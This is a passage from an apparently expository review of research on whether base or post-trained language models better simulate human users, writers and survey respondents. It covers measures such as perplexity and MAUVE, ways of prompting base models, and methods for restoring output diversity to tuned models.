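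They then measured how well each model predicted what the person had really written. They report this as perplexity, which converts a model's average surprise into a number of choices. A perplexity of 13 means that the model was as uncertain as if it had picked evenly among 13 tokens at each step. In the results for Reddit, the first figure in each cell is for the base model and the second for the tuned one:

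| Model | Perplexity of human messages | Perplexity of its own messages | MAUVE | Vendi score of eight messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 / 23.2 | 19.3 / 6.9 | 0.97 / 0.69 | 6.4 / 4.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 / 13.4 | 17.2 / 10.4 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 6.2 / 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 / 36.8 | 17.9 / 2.9 | 0.96 / 0.41 | 6.5 / 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 / 32.2 | 16.5 / 2.8 | 0.97 / 0.77 | 6.4 / 4.1 |
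| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 / 129.9 | 23.3 / 3.8 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 6.5 / 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 / 86.0 | 21.2 / 3.3 | 0.96 / 0.78 | 6.3 / 3.3 |

The base model predicted the human messages better in all 30 comparisons, across every pair and every collection. This is the study's strongest result because it is based on real messages and doesn't depend on a judge or an embedding model. The size of the gap is less certain for Qwen3. Its tuned versions normally write out their reasoning before they answer, so they may assign a lower probability to a human message simply because it starts without any reasoning.

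The figures for the models' own messages are harder to interpret. A faithful model should have the same perplexity on its own messages as on human ones, and Kang and colleagues describe the base models as close to this. But the base models' own messages had 1.2 to 1.6 times the perplexity of the human ones on Reddit, and 1.4 to 2.5 times on the two chatbot collections. This gap suggests over-dispersion, meaning that the models assign some probability to messages people seldom write. It could also mean that the human messages were unusually easy to predict, for example because chatbot users often paste in text or repeat a request.

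Base models beat their tuned versions almost as consistently on MAUVE, which compares the full set of human messages with the full set of model messages. On Reddit and the chatbot collections, base models with more than 10 billion parameters scored 0.95 to 0.97, while their tuned versions scored 0.50 to 0.90. The small Llama base model scored only 0.86 and 0.82 on the chatbot collections, but still beat its tuned version.

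The base models scored lower on the task conversations, with 0.62 to 0.71 on MultiWOZ and 0.46 to 0.64 on DialOp, although the smaller samples may account for part of the drop. Both tuned Qwen2.5 models did slightly better than their base versions on MultiWOZ. These were the only two of the 30 MAUVE comparisons in which a tuned model scored higher.

The base models' eight messages were also more varied, as measured by Vendi score. The scores probably understate the difference, because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before calculating them. But each conversation has only one real next message, so nobody knows how much eight people's messages would have differed at that point. The scores therefore show that tuning reduced variety, but not whether the base models' variety matched that of people.

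### What people do in a conversation

A simulated user also has to greet, ask, answer and change the subject as people do. Linguists call these functions dialogue acts. Kang and colleagues used a classifier to label the acts in the messages that the models wrote for MultiWOZ. Its labels exactly matched the existing annotations for 88.6 per cent of the real messages. They compared how often each act occurred in human and model messages using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. They also compared runs of three acts, in which the first two came from the real conversation and the last from the model.

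| Model | Single acts, base / tuned | Runs of three, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.198 / 0.265 | 0.346 / 0.407 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.181 / 0.195 | 0.330 / 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.168 / 0.107 | 0.325 / 0.310 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.175 / 0.119 | 0.325 / 0.321 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.190 / 0.138 | 0.338 / 0.343 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.180 / 0.184 | 0.331 / 0.389 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that base models reflect human conversational behaviour better than tuned models do, with Qwen2.5 as an exception. The table supports this only weakly. On single acts, the tuned model was closer to people in three of the six pairs, and its lead in those pairs was larger than the base model's lead in two of the other three. On runs of three acts, the base model was closer in four pairs, though the gap was large only for Llama and Qwen3-14B.

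The difference is clearer in the travel-planning conversations. Each person playing the user had a private list of preferences, such as a budget, a favourite cuisine or a park to visit. In one conversation, the partner opened by asking how the user was. The real person and a base model both replied that they were fine and said thanks. A tuned model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

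Another language model counted the wishes expressed in each message. Tuned simulators averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 per message, depending on the model, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. If developers tested an assistant on tuned simulators, it would seldom have to find out what the user wanted, so the test would be easier than real use.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the count exaggerates the difference. The tuned models tended to copy the wording of the list, which made their wishes easy to detect, whereas the base models paraphrased. The example still shows a real difference in behaviour, because the reply "I am doing great. Thanks." doesn't express a wish, even in paraphrase.

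### Was the comparison fair?

The tuned models had only a line or two of instruction. The travel-planning prompt listed the wishes but gave no advice about when to mention them, and a request to reveal them one at a time might have removed much of the excess. In tests by Lyman and colleagues, about two-thirds of tuned models' answers contained remarks in the voice of an AI assistant, but adding one sentence that asked the model not to editorialize or respond as an AI assistant reduced this to almost a quarter. Kang and colleagues therefore tested tuned models the way many people use them, rather than the best that they can do.

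Better prompts are unlikely to close the whole gap between tuned and base models. Tuned models kept rhyming when Heuser asked them not to. In the study by Peeperkorn and colleagues, they wrote less varied stories than base models even when both continued the same plain opening with no chat format.

The conversations may also have been in the models' pretraining data. All five collections come from published datasets, and Kang and colleagues report no check for overlap. If a base model had memorized some of the conversations, it would predict the real messages unusually well, which could help explain why they were less surprising to the model than its own messages. Post-training might then have weakened the memorization and widened the gap between the base and post-trained versions. Memorization can't explain everything, since a model reciting the real message would not have written eight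 very different ones. Repeating the test with conversations written after the models' training data was collected would settle whether memorization contributed.

In another context, Kang and colleagues advise against using embeddings of meaning to tell people from simulations, because such embeddings typically ignore the emotional, cultural and psychological state behind a message. Their own MAUVE scores depend on a general-purpose text embedding, so a score of 0.96 may reflect the content of the messages more than the voices in them.

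### Writing style

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tested style more directly. They took texts of many genres from a collection of contemporary British English, gave each model the first 500 words of a text, and had it write the rest. They also told tuned models to continue in the same manner and style. They then scored the human and model continuations on six dimensions of style that the linguist Douglas Biber derived from 67 features of vocabulary and grammar. One dimension runs from personal, interactive language to dense information, and another measures how much a text resembles a story.

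The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall. Its average distance from them was comparable to the distance between the first and second parts of the human texts. OpenAI's davinci-002, the oldest base model in the test, also did very well. It did best on the dimension that most other models failed, which measures how much a text relies on the reader knowing the situation instead of spelling everything out.

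The two models' results are also relevant to Gwern's worry that ChatGPT's prose has contaminated recent training data. Milička and colleagues compare davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, because it predates the spread of machine-written text. Llama 3.1 may have trained on some of that text and still came closer to human style, though other advantages may explain this.

However, the overall score is a poor measure of variety because it averages the differences between human and model texts, so opposite errors cancel out. If a model made a schoolchild's essay 5 points too formal and a lawyer's letter 5 points too informal, its average error would be zero even though it had made the two writers sound more alike. Milička and colleagues' plots of individual texts are better evidence of collapse. On two of the dimensions, the tuned Llama 3.1 produced texts with nearly the same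 scores for a number of quite different originals, while the base version's scores generally followed those of the originals.

The texts may have been in the training data here too. The researchers checked the continuations and found none that reproduced the original exactly. This rules out simple recitation, but a model could still have learned looser patterns from the texts.

### Unpredictable is not the same as human

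In tests by West and Potts, base models did better than their tuned versions at games that reward unpredictability. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place, and an opponent with access to the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. The score in each game was the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. Choosing each hiding place with equal probability would have scored 71. The larger Llama-3.1 base model scored 51, while its four tuned versions scored between −38 and 6. In rock-paper-scissors, where choosing each move with equal probability would have scored 0, the base model scored −15 and the tuned versions scored between −50 and −21.

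West and Potts point out that people share several of the tuned models' weaknesses. People favour 7 when they try to pick a random number, avoid repeats in a random sequence, and grow more confident after a good result in a game. A faithful simulation of people should therefore show these habits as strongly as people do. The experiments had no human players, so they can't show whether the base models or the tuned ones came closer to human behaviour. The results support using base models to generate unpredictable output, which is a different purpose from simulating people.

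### Choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison with human behaviour in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw compound words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to indicate whether each one existed. The researchers measured the probability that base and tuned models from three families assigned to people's responses.

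The base model did better in almost every pair, but the differences were small. Binz and colleagues report an average Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small. The gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People make characteristic mistakes when they reason, and developers train both kinds of model to avoid them.

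Loss of variety alone can't explain the gap. If tuning had only sharpened a model's probabilities, its most likely answer would have stayed the same and matched people's responses as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched them less often. The tuned models were therefore worse at predicting what people would do, as well as overconfident, and a higher temperature would correct only the overconfidence.

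The gap between base and instruction-tuned models has grown in newer models. In successive generations of Qwen, instruction tuning lowered scores by 0.02, 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even though the base models kept improving. A comparison that found little difference a few years ago might find a larger one now.

Tuning also seems to affect writing more than choices. It worsened results for the Qwen2.5 generation by only 0.04 in these experiments, yet Kang and colleagues found that it cut the MAUVE score of Qwen2.5-7B on Reddit from 0.96 to 0.41. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is plausible because pressing one of two keys gives a participant little room to express a personal style.

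Post-training can also make a model better at this. Centaur, which its developers fine-tuned on people's responses in some of these experiments, improved by 0.28 on tasks outside its training data, about twice the size of the decline caused by ordinary tuning.

### Results that favour tuned models

Lyman and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families for survey research, and concluded that neither kind is always better. In their first study, the prompt described a person who liked, disliked or felt neutral about some group, and the model had to give that person's opinion of the group. The base models' opinions matched the description nearly 80 per cent of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than the tuned models' did. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative,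 compared with 9 per cent of the tuned models' answers.

The gap came mainly from hostile opinions. When the person in the prompt felt neutral about the group, the tuned models did slightly better than the base models. The tuned models were also slightly more likely to give an opinion about cargo shorts, a topic unrelated to the rest of the description. Lyman and colleagues link this to earlier research in which tuned models were better at playing people with unusual combinations of views. A base model reproduces the combinations that are common in its training text, so a description of an unusual one may have less effect on it.

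The second study repeated the four-word task from *Out of One, Many* with simulated versions of 1,322 real respondents, this time with human answers for comparison. The tuned models mentioned social groups at rates closer to people's than the base models did. For all but one of the models, the simulated writer's party was also about as easy to guess from the tuned model's words as from the human words, or at least closer to that level than with the base model. Compared with people, the base models were too negative, while the tuned models were too positive and used less extreme words. Human respondents and base models both described Republicans more harshly than Democrats, but this difference was mostly absent from the tuned models' descriptions.

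These results contradict Kang and colleagues' claim that bias is one of the problems that post-training causes and base models do not share. The base models' excess of negative words is also a bias, and it presumably comes from their training text. Kang and colleagues concede elsewhere in the paper that web text over-represents some groups and ways of talking.

The performance of base models also depends more on the language. When Milička and colleagues repeated their test in Czech, they had no base model that worked properly, because the candidates repeated themselves or switched to English. The best result came from a tuned model, Claude 3 Opus, although hardly any model tested in English was further from human style.

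Tuned models have also had successes that involved no base model. According to Lyman and colleagues, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to predict the results of 476 experimental treatments, and the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.85. That correlation is impressive, but it concerns group averages, so it is not evidence of variety within groups.

The other success is in *Large language models pass the Turing test* (2025), where Jones and Bergen asked judges to tell people from models. Kang and colleagues report that the judges took one GPT model for the human about 70 per cent of the time. They argue that judges who could not tell the two apart would have picked the model about half the time, so these judges noticed a difference but mislabelled it. If judges score each reply for how human it seems, a model does best by always giving the type of reply that scores highest,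 while real people vary and some of their replies score lower. A test of single replies therefore rewards collapse, as the accuracy scores did in the newspaper survey.

### How to make a base model write as one person

In an interview, one person has to answer twenty questions, so a base model that writes as a different person on each run is no use. The researcher needs a context that narrows $p(z \mid \text{context})$ to one kind of person, which Kang and colleagues call binding.

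A method associated with Moon and colleagues (2024) starts the prompt with a backstory, a long account in which someone describes their own life. The survey questions follow as if the same person went on to answer them. The model can then continue a document that one person wrote, without needing an instruction to play a part.

Long texts bind well because the evidence in them multiplies. Suppose a crime writer is one of four kinds of writer and has a prior probability of 20 per cent, and each sentence of a sample is twice as likely to come from a crime writer as from any of the others. The odds start at 1 to 4 and double with every sentence:

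$$\frac{p(\text{crime writer} \mid n \text{ sentences})}{p(\text{someone else} \mid n \text{ sentences})} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 2^n$$

After five sentences the odds are 8 to 1, or 89 per cent, and after ten they are 256 to 1. Real sentences overlap in what they reveal, so the odds would grow more slowly. A label such as "crime writer" would identify the kind of writer at once but would not distinguish one crime writer from another, whereas each further page of a backstory can.

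Kang and colleagues propose replacing the backstory with a short sample of the person's own conversation. Their Reddit test often did this, because the earlier messages in a thread often included some by the person to be simulated. They suggest asking about the simulated person's age or politics afterwards, if the researcher needs that information. Asking afterwards should avoid the outsiders' portraits that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson got from labels, because a question about age in the middle of a conversation reveals little about who wrote the earlier messages.

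Binz and colleagues tested the opposite order by putting a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This changed the accuracy of predictions for individuals by between −0.02 and 0.02 on the same scale as before, for both base and tuned models. It made hardly any difference even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. The transcripts contained the participant's earlier responses, which may have supplied most of the information the interview could add.

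The evidence that base models adapt more closely to an individual writer during a conversation is still indirect. They predict a person's next message better than tuned models do, but this might be because they are better at predicting informal human writing in general. Researchers could test this by replacing the person's earlier messages with a stranger's on the same subject and measuring how much worse each model's predictions become. If base models do adapt more closely to individuals, the swap should worsen their predictions more than those of tuned models.

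## What does it cost to use a base model?

A base model continues text rather than following instructions. A researcher who wants it to answer as a nurse from Ohio has to write the beginning of a document in which the nurse's answer would naturally come next. This takes more work than writing an instruction, and the researcher has to discard more of the output.

### Writing a document for the model to continue

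Suppose a researcher wants to know how people in a small town would react to a plan to close the library on Saturdays. She writes the title and first three posts of a forum thread, with a username before each post. The first poster is annoyed because Saturday is the only day she can take her children. The second replies that the library is empty whenever he walks past. The third, who doesn't use capitals or full stops, asks if people will still be able to use the computers. The prompt ends with a fourth username and a colon. In a forum thread, a username is normally followed by that person's comment, so the model writes one.

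Kang and colleagues used this layout for their Reddit tests, with no instructions. In the travel-planning test, they put a list of the simulated person's wishes at the top of the document and the conversation below it. Springer and colleagues prompted base models to write stories with the words "Once upon a time".

The model may continue past the fourth comment, adding a fifth username and reply and eventually starting a new thread. The researcher therefore needs a rule that ends the run when the model writes the marker for a new post. Kang and colleagues also cut any text that still continued into a later post, and discarded empty replies.

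The last username in the prompt determines whom the model simulates. A new name could belong to anyone who might join the thread, so each run simulates a different person. If the prompt ends with the third poster's name, the model should continue without capitals or full stops. In one of Kang and colleagues' threads, a gamer complains in short, mostly lower-case messages that other players hate a certain character. The base model's next message for this person was "Ty, maybe im just disappointed that im not better". The gamer's actual message was about something else, but in much the same style.

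To get a hundred independent opinions, the researcher has to run the same prompt a hundred times. If the model wrote all hundred comments in one thread, later comments would respond to earlier ones, as happens in an argument but not in a survey.

For less familiar formats, the researcher can start the prompt with a few completed examples, such as two filled-in questionnaires before the blank one. The examples also affect the content. If three example posts were all furious about the library, the fourth, written by the model, would probably be furious too, so a researcher who invents the examples partly determines the result. Using real posts chosen at random would reduce this problem.

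By contrast, when Milička and colleagues gave tuned models part of a text, the models tended to treat it as a problem to solve, for example by summarizing it or answering questions in it. The models needed an explicit instruction to continue the text.

### What goes wrong

Base models sometimes write text that doesn't fit the conversation. In one chat, a person asked an assistant whether it was ChatGPT 4 and got a vague answer. The person then asked what version it was, but the base model, writing in the person's place, produced "How can we make you the me?" Kang and colleagues call such failures occasional, but they add up over a long simulation. If 5 per cent of messages made no sense, 64 per cent of twenty-message interviews would contain at least one. The nonsense would also stay in the context, where it would become evidence about who is speaking.

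Kang and colleagues also warn that a base model can lose track of a simulated person's aims in a long conversation. Their tests could not measure this directly, because each model wrote only one message, following a real conversation. In a full simulation, the model would have to keep to the person's aims with its own earlier messages as context. One of their examples shows a minor lapse even after a real conversation. The person's goals included getting the phone number, postcode and area of a college to visit. The real person asked for all three, but the base model's message only requested a college.

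Base models may also produce more harmful content, because they lack the post-training that developers use to suppress it. Kang and colleagues argue that such content can make a simulation more realistic, for example when researchers want to test how moderators handle abuse. This is reasonable if only researchers or another program read the output, but real people who share a forum with simulated ones need the usual protection. Some of the hostility is also unrealistic. Lyman and colleagues found that base models described political parties more negatively than people did.

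A simulated person may also know too much. Kang and colleagues call this the problem of "nescience", or not knowing, and believe it affects base and tuned models alike. It is hard to get a model trained on Wikipedia to answer like a child who hasn't read it. Base models reproduce typical false beliefs and wrong methods, but usually less often than people do. A teacher who practised on simulated pupils would therefore see fewer misunderstandings than real pupils have.

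This seems to conflict with the mixture formula, since a perfect mixture would reproduce each writer's mistakes at the right rate. One likely explanation is that people seldom write about things they don't know. A pupil who has never heard of photosynthesis doesn't post an explanation of it, so the training text contains too few examples of such ignorance for the model to learn from.

The same gap affects whole groups of people. Milička and colleagues note that models can't simulate someone who is illiterate, because such people are missing from the training data. They also report that GPT-3's training text was about 93 per cent English, with French next at 1.8 per cent. Kang and colleagues don't identify which groups the mixture over-represents. A researcher can partly correct the proportions by choosing whose posts go in the prompt, but only for kinds of people that the model has learned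 to imitate.

Some behaviour is rare in the training text whoever the writer is. Most written conversations are short, so few texts other than diaries record how a person changes over months or years. People also write about what they intend to do, which often differs from what they do. Kang and colleagues therefore suggest setting the simulation after the event and asking the simulated person what they did. According to them, simulated people's answers to personality questionnaires match human norms well, but the correlations between traits are too strong. They attribute this to the small number of texts in which one writer describes several of their own traits.

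### Counting only the good outputs

Variety has little practical value if most of the outputs are useless. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore measured "effective semantic diversity", which counts only variety among outputs of adequate quality. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 at writing programs and stories.

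The 108 programming tasks described the input but left open what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if all their results matched. The score is the number of different valid programs divided by 32. A base model with eight valid programs that all do different things would score 0.25, while a tuned model with 30 valid programs that do only 12 different things would score 0.375.

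When quality counted, preference-tuned models beat base models by a Cohen's $d$ of 1.29 for programs and 1.53 for stories, both large by convention. On measures that ignored quality, base models were ahead by 2.29 for programs and 4.58 for stories. A comparison of valid programs alone, which left out the base models, found that preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than models with only SFT. Their overall advantage over the SFT models therefore came from writing more valid programs.

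The programming results may understate what base models can do. One of the three prompt formats included no examples, which is a poor way to prompt a base model. But weak prompting is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the other two formats each included two examples.

For the 100 story prompts, a language model rated the quality $q$ of each story and the similarity $s$ of each pair, both from 0 to 1. The score for a pair of stories is

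$$d = q_1\, q_2\, (1 - s)$$

This measure suits anyone who will throw away the bad outputs, such as a writer looking for ideas or a developer generating training data. Excluding gibberish from a simulation also makes sense, because gibberish represents nobody. But the measure is misleading if "quality" means good writing. Suppose that, among the four kinds of story writer, stories by the same kind have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. If the judge gives schoolchildren's stories a quality of 0.3 and all others 1, the human mix of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent scores 0.41. A model that kept the other three kinds in proportion but never wrote as a schoolchild would score 0.57, higher than the real population, even though it left out 30 per cent of that population.

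For a simulation, the judge should assess whether someone in the population could plausibly have written the text at that point. This standard would exclude a jumble of words but allow clumsy homework, and it could allow a beginner's program even if it crashed.

### How untuned are today's base models?

Some writing by chat models gets into pretraining text by accident, as Gwern feared, but developers also add machine-written text on purpose. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on this for Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee AI.

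DatologyAI, which prepared the data, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion of these were web text rephrased by models, for example as questions and answers or in a more instructive tone. The full training mix contained 20 trillion tokens, from which the developers drew 17 trillion in the same proportions. If all the synthetic text went into the mix, it made up about 40 per cent of it.

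Rephrasing preserves much of the information in a page but may replace the writer's voice. If a memoir is rewritten as questions and answers, a model trained on the result learns partly to imitate the rewriting model. These figures come from one developer, so they don't show how much machine-written text other base models were trained on, or how much of the open web is machine-written.

Many developers also add instruction data before pretraining ends, typically in the second and third phases, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* announces two base versions from the same training run. Trinity-Large-Base is the finished model after 17 trillion tokens, and TrueBase is a copy saved at 10 trillion tokens, which the company describes as free of instruction data. The first phase covered about 11 trillion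 tokens, so TrueBase was saved before the second began.

Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base* states that the finished version also predates any instruction tuning. Both descriptions can be true if the later phases of pretraining included instruction data, since developers don't count training on it there as instruction tuning. A model labeled "base" may therefore have trained on an assistant's answers. Even TrueBase probably trained on some machine-written text, because all three phases used the same kinds of data in different proportions.

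The measurements so far don't show serious damage from assistant text in the training data. The Qwen3 base models came out in 2025, long after ChatGPT, yet they scored almost as well on MAUVE in Kang and colleagues' Reddit test as the older Llama 3.1 base model. This evidence is indirect, because MAUVE is a weak test of voice and we don't know how much assistant text each model was trained on. Running the same test on TrueBase and Trinity-Large-Base would be more informative. But Trinity-Large-Base was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens, with a gradually decreasing learning rate, so the later data might not explain every difference.

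### Which base models can researchers get?

The companies behind the strongest assistants, such as Claude and Gemini, don't release their base models, so researchers depend on developers who publish model weights. The largest of these models need a lot of hardware. The table gives the memory needed to hold each model's weights at the common precision of two bytes per parameter.

| Base model | Parameters | Memory for the weights |
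|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 28 GB |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 48 GB |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 240 GB |
| Trinity Large (either version) | 398 billion | 796 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB |

Trinity Large uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed but not the memory. Arcee AI published TrueBase for research under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* used the base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super in September 2026 and had to teach it the chat format with 200,000 conversations.

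Larger base models may be worth the expense. Springer and colleagues compared stories by base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models varied more in features such as the setting, genre and main character's name, while larger tuned models varied less. Some of the extra variety could be off-topic text, and the study had no human-written sample to show how much variety was right. Kang and colleagues got good results with models of 24 billion parameters or fewer, which can run on a single high-end graphics card.

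No single figure measures how far these base models lag behind the strongest tuned ones. Ordinary tests consist of questions or tasks, so a base model loses points for failing to follow the format as well as for lacking ability. The Olmo 3 base model, for example, solved far fewer school maths problems than its Think version, although both had the same pretraining. For simulation, it would be better to compare open base models with the unreleased ones behind Claude or Gemini, but outsiders can't. Speaking about the company's own product, Arcee's chief technology officer told VentureBeat that TrueBase was among the best base models in the world.

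An older base model is probably somewhat less accurate, since Binz and colleagues found that newer generations of Qwen base models predicted people's responses better. The comparisons with people have mostly used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models from 2024 and 2025, and it is not yet clear whether Trinity Large or Nemotron 3 Super would do better.

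## Can a tuned model be given back its range?

Researchers who find base models too awkward to use, or who can't get a strong enough one, can try to widen the range of a tuned model instead. The easiest methods change only the sampling or the prompt. Others use the base model as a helper or train the tuned model further. Most of these methods simply aim for more variety, which helps a simulation only if it brings the output closer to what people write.

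### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature can undo narrowing if tuning has raised every probability to the same power. The tuned model that wrote the four kinds of story in shares of 64, 27, 8 and 1 per cent had in effect cubed the human shares. A temperature of 3 takes the cube root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 100 per cent, which restores the human shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent exactly.

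But tuning can also change the order. Suppose raters dislike clumsy prose, so that schoolchildren's stories become the rarest kind:

| Kind of writer | Human writers | Sharpened model | Sharpened, temperature 3 | Reordered model | Reordered, temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy hobbyist | 40% | 64% | 40% | 64% | 40% |
| Schoolchild | 30% | 27% | 30% | 1% | 10% |
| Crime writer | 20% | 8% | 20% | 27% | 30% |
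| Memoirist | 10% | 1% | 10% | 8% | 20% |
| Collision ratio | 1 | 1.63 | 1 | 1.63 | 1 |

At a temperature of 3, the reordered model has the right amount of variety but writes twice as many memoirs as people do and a third as many school stories. No temperature can fix this, because changing the temperature raises all the probabilities to the same power, which never changes their order. Higher temperatures only bring the shares closer to an even split.

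Even the favourable case is unrealistic, because a temperature of 3 would probably turn the rest of the story into nonsense. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked the tuned Llama-3.1-8B to invent people. The model named more than a tenth of them Astrid, and changing the temperature sharply reduced quality without solving the problem. Springer and colleagues sampled stories from their own fine-tuned models at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. Higher settings made the stories worse and, beyond a certain point, added no variety. Neither test compared the models' output with human writing.

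### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling*, which attributes much of the narrowing to typicality bias, proposes asking the model for several answers in one reply, each with its probability. For example, a user might ask for five story openings and the probability of each. A program can then pick one at random, weighted by the stated probabilities.

The method relies on a difference between what a model writes and what it can describe. A model that writes fantasy 97 per cent of the time may still have learned in pretraining that many people write other things. A list containing only fantasy is a poor answer to a request for a range of stories. The method requires little more than an ordinary request, and it works with assistants whose developers don't reveal token probabilities.

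For a simulation, the stated probabilities also have to be right. A model that lists all four kinds of story but gives each a probability of 25 per cent has replaced mode collapse with over-dispersion. The answers in a list are also not independent. The model has the first four in its context when it writes the fifth, so it may avoid repeats more than separate people would, as tuned models did when West and Potts asked them for ten random numbers in a row.

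Springer and colleagues tested a similar method on tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They asked for several stories in the same conversation and told the model to vary them, but did not ask for probabilities. The stories differed more in setting, genre, names and other features than stories from separate requests, but less than those from the base models. Having the model list ideas first and then write from them also produced less variety than the base models did. The researchers had no human stories for comparison, and they measured content rather than voice.

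A researcher could also ask the model for a list of writers instead of stories, with entries such as "a retired nurse, 5 per cent". This might correct the mix of writers, but the model would still have to write as each one from a short description, so the result would have the same weaknesses as any other persona prompt.

### Mixing in the base model's probabilities

Peeperkorn and colleagues propose conformative decoding, which runs a tuned model and its base model side by side. At each step, the tuned model gives its probabilities for the next token, and the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together cover 95 per cent. It then combines the two models' probabilities for the remaining tokens:

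$$\log p_{\text{mix}} = \gamma \log p_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\gamma) \log p_{\text{base}} + \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one, and the software samples the next token from them. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the only setting tested, both models have equal weight. A higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to the tuned model in the formula, so it should reduce diversity, but Peeperkorn and colleagues write that it would increase diversity.

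The cut to 95 per cent prevents the base model from introducing nonsense but also limits how much variety it can restore. Suppose each kind of writer is again recognizable from the first word. If the tuned model's shares are 64, 27, 8 and 1 per cent, the cut removes the memoirists. Mixing in a base model with the human shares then gives 55, 31 and 14 per cent for the other three kinds, and the collision ratio falls from 1.63 to 1.40. If the tuned model wrote fantasy 97 per cent of the time, only fantasy would survive the cut, and the base model would not affect the choice. In early trials, mixing the probabilities before the cut added more variety but often produced poor text.

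Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the method on five tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same 53 writing prompts as before. Stories written to the same prompt became more varied for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, whose wording became slightly less varied. Tuning had reduced Llama's variety the least, so the method may help mainly where the loss is large.

This test compared the output with human stories, which the temperature tests did not do. MAUVE and recall improved for all five models, and their stories stayed as close to human ones as before. The paper calls the gains modest. The test shows better coverage of human stories in general, but it did not measure whether each continuation sounded more like the writer of its opening.

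The method requires holding both models in memory and running both for every token. It also requires access to their probabilities, so it cannot be used with assistants whose base versions are not public.

### Letting a tuned model choose

In the tandem models of Kang and colleagues, a base model writes several candidates for a person's next message, and a tuned model picks one. The tuned model has to return its choice word for word, so it can reject candidates that make no sense but can't rewrite any of them in an assistant's voice.

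Kang and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the selector first writes a short plan of what the simulated person believes, wants and intends to do, and then scores the candidates. In the other, the selector checks the candidates in order and takes the first that meets every criterion on a list. The table shows scores for candidates written by the base version of Mistral-Small-24B and selected by the tuned Qwen3-14B, alongside scores for the base and tuned Mistral models used alone.

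| Conversations | MAUVE, base / tandem / tuned | Vendi score, base / tandem / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 / 0.93 / 0.90 | 6.2 / 5.4 / 5.1 |
| WildChat | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.62 | 6.0 / 5.1 / 5.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 / 0.94 / 0.70 | 6.2 / 5.3 / 5.3 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 / 0.87 / 0.67 | 5.1 / 3.9 / 3.9 |
| DialOp | 0.59 / 0.57 / 0.49 | 6.4 / 5.8 / 4.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, tandem models achieve the best overall accuracy and diversity. The scores don't support the claim about diversity, since the tandem's messages were less varied than the base model's in all five collections. On WildChat they were even less varied than the tuned Mistral's. The lower variety isn't necessarily a fault, because the base model may have been too varied.

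On MAUVE, which uses a human reference, the tandem mostly matched the base model. It did much better on MultiWOZ, where each person has a task to complete and a candidate that ignores the task is easy to reject. Its dialogue acts there were also closer to people's than any single model's were, with a divergence of 0.088 compared with 0.181 for the base Mistral.

That success depended on the pair of models. With the Qwen3-14B base model writing the candidates, MAUVE on MultiWOZ was 0.40, compared with 0.71 for the same base model alone. Kang and colleagues don't explain the drop. When the tuned Qwen3-14B both wrote the candidates and chose among them, the score was 0.10, so a good selector can't make up for poor candidates.

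The selection rule also matters. Suppose a base model writes eight candidate stories in the human shares, and the selector takes a fantasy story whenever there is one. At least one of the eight will be fantasy 98 per cent of the time, so the tandem collapses to fantasy even though the base model hasn't collapsed. A selector that takes the first candidate that makes sense would preserve the human shares, provided the stories from all four kinds of writer make sense equally often. If it also rejected half of the schoolchildren's stories as badly written, their share would fall from 30 to 18 per cent. Taking the first acceptable candidate therefore seems safer, but the published scores don't compare the two rules.

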